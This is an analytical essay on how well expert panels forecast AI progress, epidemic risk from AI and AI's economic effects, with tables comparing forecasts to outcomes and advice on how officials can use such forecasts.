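Two hypothetical panels, each with two experts, forecast the share of a country's office jobs that AI will replace. On the first, one expert expects 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On the second, both expect 20%, each with a standard deviation of about 11.2 points.

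| | Average forecast | Doubt within experts | Disagreement between experts | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 20% | 5² = 25 | 10² = 100 | 125 |
| Second panel | 20% | 11.2² ≈ 125 | 0 | 125 |

The two panels have the same average and total spread, but a minister should respond to them differently. With the first panel, she should ask the experts why they disagree, check their past accuracy and look for evidence that would soon show who is right. If she consults only one of them, she will be much too confident, whichever one she picks. With the second panel, a second opinion adds nothing. She needs a policy that works reasonably well over a wide range of outcomes, or one she can change later.

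Across all the LEAP questions that allow this calculation, disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variance and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. An official who sees only the range of the experts' medians, or only a single adviser's range, therefore misses about half of the total uncertainty. The split varies with the question and the date. For the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, disagreement accounts for 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030. Both components are larger for 2030, but disagreement increases by a larger proportion.

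These percentages are less exact than they look. The calculation needs each expert's whole distribution, and FRI has to guess the outer half from the shape of a standard curve. The calculation also doesn't correct for overconfidence. If LEAP's experts are as overconfident as the specialists who forecast Covid-19 deaths, the true share of doubt is higher than 49%, and settling every disagreement between the experts would leave more uncertainty than the figures suggest.

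The split also doesn't show what the experts disagree about. The four communities give similar forecasts, so the disagreement can't be explained by economists being more sceptical than engineers. On economic questions, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. For an official concerned with growth or jobs, another question about the speed of AI progress would therefore be less useful than one about what firms and workers will do once they have highly capable AI.

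## What the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast and what happened

In the summer and autumn of 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast how far AI would get by 2030 and 2040. The table compares the median answers reported by Murphy and colleagues with the latest figures. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. "Similar" means close to the experts' answer.

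| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar | 27% | 40.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| American working hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 18% | Similar | 10% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Share of American electricity used for AI, 2030 | 7% | 6% | Similar | About 1% in 2024 |
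| AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps, by the end of 2027 | 10% | Similar | Similar | Solved in September 2026 |
| The same, by 2040 | 60% | Similar | Similar | As above |
| American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% | 0.27% in late 2024 |
| Sales of newly approved American drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% | Too early |

Experts usually expected more progress than superforecasters, and the public usually expected the least. In 68 forecasts, the direction that meant more progress was clear. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of these. Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69%, and where they differed, the superforecasters nearly always expected less. However, the 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, and superforecasters sometimes broke the pattern,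 expecting fewer driverless rides than the public did and more AI-discovered drugs than the experts did.

### The forecasts that were too low

When FRI published these results in November 2025, the FrontierMath record was 29%, and the experts' forecast of 31% for the end of the year looked very accurate. By the end of December the record was 40.7%, just inside the typical expert's middle range of 23% to 41%. Scores then rose much faster than most experts had expected. Todd reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026, while the median expert's 75th percentile forecast for the end of 2030 was 93%.

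Todd describes his forecast of 32% as being for the end of 2026. But FRI asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so his forecast was almost certainly for the end of 2025, the same date as in AI Digest's open survey. Respondents to that survey came closer than the panel, but they also had a higher starting point, which Epoch AI gives as 24%, the score of OpenAI's o3 model. FRI showed its panelists a record of 19%, and this lower figure may explain part of their larger error.

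The fourth survey, in November and December 2025, covered AI performance on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and according to Todd, the record had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

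A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2's score meant solving five of 15 problems. FRI asked for the highest score by any model, and with so few problems, luck can raise that record. If 20 models each had an independent 14% chance of solving each problem, there would be a 62% chance that at least one solved five or more. Luck could therefore have produced the 33% score, but the chance that any of those models would reach 53% is below 1%.

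METR measures AI models' "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete with a given success rate. It measures length by the time a human expert needs. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges.

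The panel's longer-range forecast is hard to reconcile with its short-range one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected this in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. Many panelists may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or answered the two questions without comparing them.

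Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it was already $100 billion in July.

The experts also underestimated AI use at work, because their starting figure was too low. The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 4% of working hours in 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The panelists had started from an estimate of 2%, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. They therefore expected use to double. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, use grew by only about 40%, so the experts overestimated the growth.

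### The Millennium problems

In September 2026 OpenAI used AI to solve the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By djbinder's account, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. A year earlier, the median expert had given such a result a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance by the end of 2030. Only one expert in ten had given 44.5% or more for the 2027 date.

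In their explanations, many panelists with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would know within "a year or year and a half". Others dismissed such statements from companies. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current systems could only produce new results that leading mathematicians would find very easy. Hassabis's timing was nearly right, although a rival company reached a solution first.

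The 2027 question could still resolve as "no". Several panelists gave low forecasts because the prize rules require at least two years between a proof's publication and the award. If FRI waits for the award, a proof published in September 2026 cannot count before September 2028. The panelists who said 3% would then score very well, even though AI had already done what the question was meant to test.

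### What forecasters got right

Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. LEAP's median expert expected the number of American white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, well below the 6.8% that the recent trend would give. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of more than 4%.

The economic forecasts have not faced a hard test, because few people expected large effects by 2026. The deadlines for even the most dramatic predictions from company leaders have not passed. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That August, Elon Musk agreed with a social media user who thought AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

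In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) suggests why rapid progress on benchmarks might not have changed the economy much. He compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google observed when using AI for their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, AI's performance in real work lags its benchmark performance by about three years. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than test problems. If he is right, panelists who doubted that AI would soon change office work may have been roughly correct about that, even if they underestimated progress on benchmarks.

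### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

FRI plans to measure the accuracy of LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public as questions resolve, but it had apparently not published an accuracy report by December 2026. After the fourth survey, it did say that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress on programming problems.

Todd has published his own ranking in the meantime. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and suggests that whatever they promised within six months would arrive in six to 18 months.

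To reach this ranking, Todd compared other people's forecasts with figures he had published in March 2025 and five forecasts he had made as a LEAP panelist. He also added examples such as AI Impacts' survey of researchers. By his count, three of his five panel forecasts were within his stated range and the other two were much too low.

Five questions are too few to rank the forecasters, and the outcomes are closely related because scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and revenue all depended on the same models improving quickly. Todd also chose the comparisons and was one of the forecasters he compared. He had argued in print that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the results support his side of the argument, although he does report his own mistakes. He did not use a scoring rule, and the groups did not all answer the same questions.

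LEAP offers little support for ranking superforecasters last in accuracy. Their forecasts were mostly close to the experts', and they expected AI to reach the eight-hour time horizon two years earlier than the experts did. Better evidence for that ranking comes from the 2022 tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute also found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

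Todd's favourable view of company leaders also seems to conflict with AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard of prominent predictions. By September 2026 its editors had settled five forecasts and marked four as misses, three of them by company leaders. Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei that it would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. The two assessments differ partly because the scorecard counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd would call it nearly right. For a government preparing over several years, how late a prediction was matters more than whether it missed its date, though "smarter than any human" is too vague for its lateness to be measured. The editors also chose the "loudest" predictions,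 which may be worse than the leaders' usual ones.

Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. It is a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI fully automates programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that 12 months of the story took about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. The original figure depended on the averaging method. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they preferred to group the predictions by category first.

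Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, and Naam's comparison gives a much worse result. The time horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's real work. But even this aggressive scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario sets its most alarming events later, and its fairly accurate account of 2025 and 2026 is only modest evidence that they will happen.

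### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd attributes his errors partly to often forecasting a point about halfway between a faster and a slower trend in AI progress. He did this because progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last.

Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months on the fast trend or every seven months on the slow one. After two years it will be 64 hours on the fast trend or about 11 on the slow one. A forecaster who takes the midpoint in doublings will say 26 hours, which is wrong by a factor of 2.4 whichever trend holds. The midpoint is still a reasonable forecast if both trends seem equally likely and the stated range covers both results. It is a mistake if the range is too narrow, or if the forecaster still gives the slow trend half the weight after a year of evidence for the fast one.

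In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes such a case. In January 2026 the longest time horizon at 50% success was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 because progress might have accelerated. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for a newer model. The uncertainty range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra, who by then worked at METR, already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

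Todd's second explanation is that he read benchmark scores on a linear scale. When progress is steady, he writes, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling once they pass 50%, so it is more useful to think in odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems not solved. If the odds double each year from a starting score of 10%, the scores are:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
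|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% | 88% |

Someone who saw the first eight-point rise and assumed the same rise every year would forecast 58% for year six, 30 points too low. On this kind of S-shaped curve, scores rise fastest around 50% and slow only near the top. The record LEAP panelists had just seen on FrontierMath was 19%, which comes before the steepest part, but many of those with low forecasts thought that the fastest progress was over and that scores were approaching the flat end of the curve.

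The panelists' explanations also show the influence of base rates, meaning how often similar things happened in the past. Many of those who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem noted that people had solved only one in 25 years. That rate, 4% a year, implies about a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and about 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' medians were 10% and 20%. The match may be partly a coincidence, because these medians fall between very high and very low forecasts. Still, the medians for 2027 and 2030 left almost no room for AI to speed up mathematics. For 2040, the same rate implies about 46%, and the experts gave 60%.

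Panelists also mentioned driverless cars, which had taken longer than promised, and Murphy and colleagues compare AI with fusion power, whose supporters have consistently been too optimistic. Such comparisons make sense for technologies that have to work in the physical world or pass through slow institutions, but software that proves theorems has to do neither. The same caution worked better in forecasting employment, where many panelists argued that new technologies rarely destroy as many jobs as people fear.

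### How the panel changed its mind

The spring 2026 survey repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

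These changes are small, given that AI exceeded several of the panel's forecasts during those nine months. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters revised the most and nearly caught up with the experts. Small revisions may be reasonable, since a programming score is weak evidence of how society will look in 2040, and the survey took place before the Navier–Stokes result.

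FRI also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected that agreement by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047.

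The experts' "median forecast" of 2050 in FRI's headline is conditional on the panel agreeing at some point before 2100. With an 80% chance of that agreement, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, although the headline is easy to misread as 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is about 2057.

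### Forecasts about research and risk

The fourth survey was about AI's effect on AI research and the companies doing it. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, 2.6 times the 2024 figure. People with no more than a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, down from 15% in 2023, and the experts expected the share to stay near that level until 2040. Some panelists blamed AI and others the wider economy, so a minister can learn little from their agreement on the number about whether retraining programmes would help.

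In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Panelists also estimated the probability of a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity, if AI progress by 2030 is slow and if it is rapid.

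| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave 10% for 2100, below the 12% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament without assuming any particular speed. This doesn't show that specialists have become less worried, because LEAP's experts come from more fields. Slowing AI down also wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by the difference between the columns, because rapid progress may be more likely in a world that already has weak regulation or an arms race.

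Another question in that survey shows how much can depend on resolution criteria. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because the models were already public, so anyone using the forecast to judge how soon governments would intervene would have missed a highly relevant event.

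### Using forecasts that start too low

Frequently revised forecasts help officials only if they can still act on the revisions. An education ministry that writes guidance on chatbots every year can use the latest forecast, but an energy ministry has to plan power stations years ahead. If AI turns out to need 14% of American electricity in 2030 rather than the 7% that the median expert expected, a corrected forecast in 2029 will come several years too late.

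New information should also be as likely to make a good forecast look too low as too high. If officials can predict that the panel's next forecast of a benchmark score will be higher, they should plan for the higher figure now. But they would be wrong to raise every LEAP forecast, because the experts overestimated the growth of AI use at work and so far have not been too cautious about jobs. After underestimating several benchmarks, Todd forecast $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and now thinks that may be too high.

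For some decisions, a government doesn't need to forecast when AI will reach a given benchmark score. It can decide in advance to act once AI reaches that score, for example by paying for safety tests or briefing the agencies responsible. The score has to be low enough to leave time to act. FrontierMath scores rose from 41% to 94% in about nine months, so a threshold of 90% would have given almost no warning.

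When a plan requires a specific date or quantity, officials can choose which part of the forecast to plan for. If an electricity shortage would cost three times as much as a surplus of the same size, building for the 75th percentile of the forecast costs less on average than building for the median. The typical expert's 75th percentile for AI's share of American electricity in 2030 was 12%. Even that may be too low if the experts are overconfident, as they were about FrontierMath.

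## Two panels asked what policies would achieve: AI-enabled epidemics and the economy

Most of LEAP's questions are about what will happen. The answers can help officials prepare, but officials also need to know what their own choices would change. In two other studies, FRI and its collaborators asked about this directly. In the first, biosecurity specialists estimated how much certain safeguards would reduce the risk of a human-caused epidemic as AI improves. In the second, economists estimated how six policies would affect growth and employment.

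Conditional forecasts come closest to what a policymaker needs because they estimate the result of each choice separately. If experts expect 100 deaths a year without a law and 60 with it, she can weigh saving 40 lives a year against the law's cost. An ordinary forecast of 80 deaths might mean only that the experts think the law has an even chance of passing.

### How two correct forecasts can mislead

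The main problem with asking what will happen if a policy is adopted is that its adoption is also evidence about the conditions that led to it. This can make safety laws seem to cause accidents. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of destroying many jobs in the next few years, and a government programme would lower unemployment by one percentage point whether or not that happens. Parliament is much more likely to pass the programme if jobs disappear.

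| | Chance | Unemployment without the programme | Unemployment with it | Chance that parliament passes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many jobs disappear | 50% | 10% | 9% | 80% |
| Few jobs disappear | 50% | 5% | 4% | 20% |

A forecaster who learns that the programme has passed should think there is an 80% chance that many jobs have disappeared, so her forecast of unemployment is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 4% = 8%. If the programme fails, her forecast is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%. Both forecasts are correct, but an official who subtracts one from the other will think the programme raises unemployment by two points, when it lowers it by one.

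Organisers can avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that parliament decides by tossing a coin. The chance of heavy job losses then stays at 50% either way, and the forecasts become 6.5% with the programme and 7.5% without it. The difference is the programme's effect. In practice, though, parliaments don't make decisions at random. Organisers can score an ordinary conditional forecast if its condition occurs, but to score a forecast of a policy's effect they need an experiment or something close to one.

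### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories and think-tank researchers, and 59% had both biosecurity and laboratory experience, according to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

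The median expert said 0.3%. FRI then described 13 things that AI models might be able to do by early 2026 and asked the experts how each would change their estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI could do that. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

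The generalists' answers were similar to the experts', whereas the two groups disagreed about AI catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. But their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because both groups were badly wrong about the part of the study that could soon be checked. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, TIME reports, and by April tests had shown that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists.

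By the experts' own estimates, the risk had therefore risen fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. But an expert who expected this result in the 2030s would conclude from seeing it by early 2026 that AI in general was improving much faster than she had thought. Part of the increase may reflect what else she would then expect AI to do by 2028, and not only the virology skill that the test measures. If so, stopping models from answering virology questions would not bring the risk all the way back down.

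It is also unclear whether experts changed their minds as they had predicted. Some time after August 2025, FRI put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast was still 0.3%, even though AI had passed the virology test months earlier and the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two samples may have held different views from the start, and some respondents may not have known about the test result. FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a fairer check.

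### What the safeguards would be worth

FRI also asked participants to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus. The median expert then put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if two sets of safeguards were in place. First, AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety rules, and would not let the public download the most advanced models, since users could then remove the protections. Second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

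By this estimate, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. This comparison is less prone to the trap than most because both forecasts assume the same AI capability, so forecasters can't take the safeguards as a sign that AI has become more dangerous. They could still take them as a sign that governments are competent or are reacting to a recent scare.

The 0.4% is also an estimate for a package of policies that no single government can deliver. A parliament that can pass a screening law but can't control what foreign AI companies release would need an estimate for screening alone.

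The United States is still deciding its policy on screening. Screening was largely voluntary for decades, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, until the Biden administration made some federal funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. A Trump administration executive order has since put more emphasis on enforcement.

A rough calculation shows how an official could use the forecast. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model to estimate how much AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. In one scenario the chance rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued in the report at about $100 billion. That increase is also 0.85 points. If the epidemics are equally severe, FRI's package would be worth about $100 billion a year in a world where AI had given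 half of non-experts this ability. An official who thinks such a world has a 5% chance could justify spending up to $5 billion a year on the package without knowing when or whether the capability will arrive.

### A trial with 153 novices

The virology test measures whether AI can answer an expert's question as well as an expert can, not whether a beginner with AI can do the laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site tested whether beginners could do that work with AI in the summer of 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

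The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned half of them to use the internet without AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

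Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

There were signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved.

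The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers within two months. It provides little evidence about people with some training, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the steps separately rather than as one project, which made the trial easier than real life. But the short time limit and the participants' inexperience with AI may have made it harder. The models are also now more than a year old.

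For its safeguards forecast, the panel assumed a world in which half of non-experts could make a dangerous virus. In the trial, about one in twenty participants completed three of the steps such work involves, with or without AI. This result does not refute the panel, but it shows that the assumption was far from being met.

### How well forecasters predicted the trial

Random assignment made the two groups alike except in their access to AI, so the trial was also a rare chance to score forecasts of cause and effect. Before the results were known, the 77 people in FRI's later survey predicted what share of each group would complete the core tasks.

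| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Parry and colleagues note that superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, with biosecurity experts in between, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The superforecasters' lead came from guessing more accurately how hard the work was, not from judging how much AI would help. They expected AI to add eight percentage points to the success rate, doubling it. The virologists expected it to add ten points, an increase of only a third because their starting figure was much higher. Neither group was clearly better at predicting the effect of AI, which is what an official deciding whether to restrict AI models needs to know.

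Specialists and generalists both underestimated how soon AI would pass the virology test, a written test about laboratory work, but overestimated how much it would help beginners do that work. Naam found a similar gap between AI's benchmark scores and its performance in companies' own research. Officials who raise experts' forecasts because AI keeps doing better on benchmarks than the experts predicted could make forecasts of its practical effects less accurate.

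Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates had run from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. In the second, the estimates were closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so some of the new agreement may be conformity.

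FRI asked the forecasters how they would react to a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the group with AI succeeded and 5% of the group without it, their median forecast of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. They expected much lower success rates, with 7% of the AI group succeeding in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A government that paid for regular repeats would learn whether those forecasts were too low, and would get a warning based on what people can do rather than on a test score.

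### Three speeds of AI progress and the American economy

The second panel's subject, the economy, has far better statistics. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated the results in 2026 as a working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

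Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished it. The economists who did were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited, and only two belonged to the group that Karger and colleagues had picked for being well known. Weighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference to most results.

Participants considered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, slow, moderate and rapid, which were similar to those in LEAP's first survey. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. The table shows their median forecasts, first with no scenario assumed and then assuming rapid progress.

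| | Recent figure | 2030 | 2030, rapid progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The economists forecast growth of 2.0% in the years to 2030 if AI progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate. Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. A finance minister who saw only that figure would think the economists expected nothing unusual, although they gave a one in seven chance to the scenario with 3.3% growth.

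Even the rapid scenario is milder than what some technologists predict. Growth of 3.5% would be a little slower than in the post-war boom, and the richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in the 1930s. The AI specialists expected growth of 5.3% by 2050 if progress is rapid, but no group came near the 30% that some writers have discussed. Karger and colleagues suggest that showing participants so much historical data may have kept their forecasts close to it.

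The medians also don't show how unsure the economists were. Karger and colleagues combined the individual forecasts and found about a one in seven chance that, after rapid progress, fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. Tens of millions of people would have left the workforce, and a welfare ministry that planned only for the median of 55% would be unprepared.

The paper's best-known estimate is that rapid AI progress would lead to about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. This comes from comparing a scenario of rapid progress, in which the share of adults in the labour force falls to 55.0%, with one of slow progress, in which it falls to 59.2%. Among about 270 million adults, that 4.2-point gap is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down. They warn that the gap is not purely the effect of AI, because a world with rapid progress would probably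 differ in other ways too. It might, for example, have looser regulation or more investment, either of which would affect employment. Comparing forecasts under different policies raises the same problem.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variance in the economists' forecasts into four parts. As in LEAP, they separated each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. They split each of these into the variance between scenarios and the variance that remains once the scenario is fixed.

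| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's doubt about the economy, given the scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's doubt about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the economy accounts for over 50 times as much of the variance in growth forecasts as disagreement about AI progress. A quarter of the economists gave rapid AI progress less than about a 7% chance, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point difference in that probability changes the overall growth forecast by about 0.13 points. When they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still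 ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

The result therefore depends on who was on the panel. If all the panelists had expected rapid progress to bring 15% growth, the same 13-point gap would have changed their overall forecasts by about 1.7 points, and the speed of AI would have mattered a great deal. Even if Cunningham is wrong about these economists, he may be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect such growth.

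Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have disagreed about AI even within the same scenario. The "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI that only just qualifies while another imagined AI far more advanced. The researchers think the effect is small, because participants' written explanations suggest that they understood the scenarios in similar ways. LEAP's results provide some support for this, since its panelists gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026 but made much the same economic forecasts.

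### Six policies

Participants then estimated how six policies would affect growth and the share of adults in the labour force. Karger and colleagues told them to judge each policy in isolation and ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt it, much as if a coin toss had decided its adoption. Many participants thought rapid AI progress would make safety-net policies more likely, and some thought it would make a universal basic income inevitable. Without the instruction, participants forecasting the effects of a basic income would have assumed that AI had already transformed the country.

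The table gives the economists' median estimates for 2030, in percentage points. Two numbers appear where the estimates with and without rapid progress differed.

| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on adults in the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | +0.1 to +0.2 | +0.5 to +1 |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 0 | 0 |
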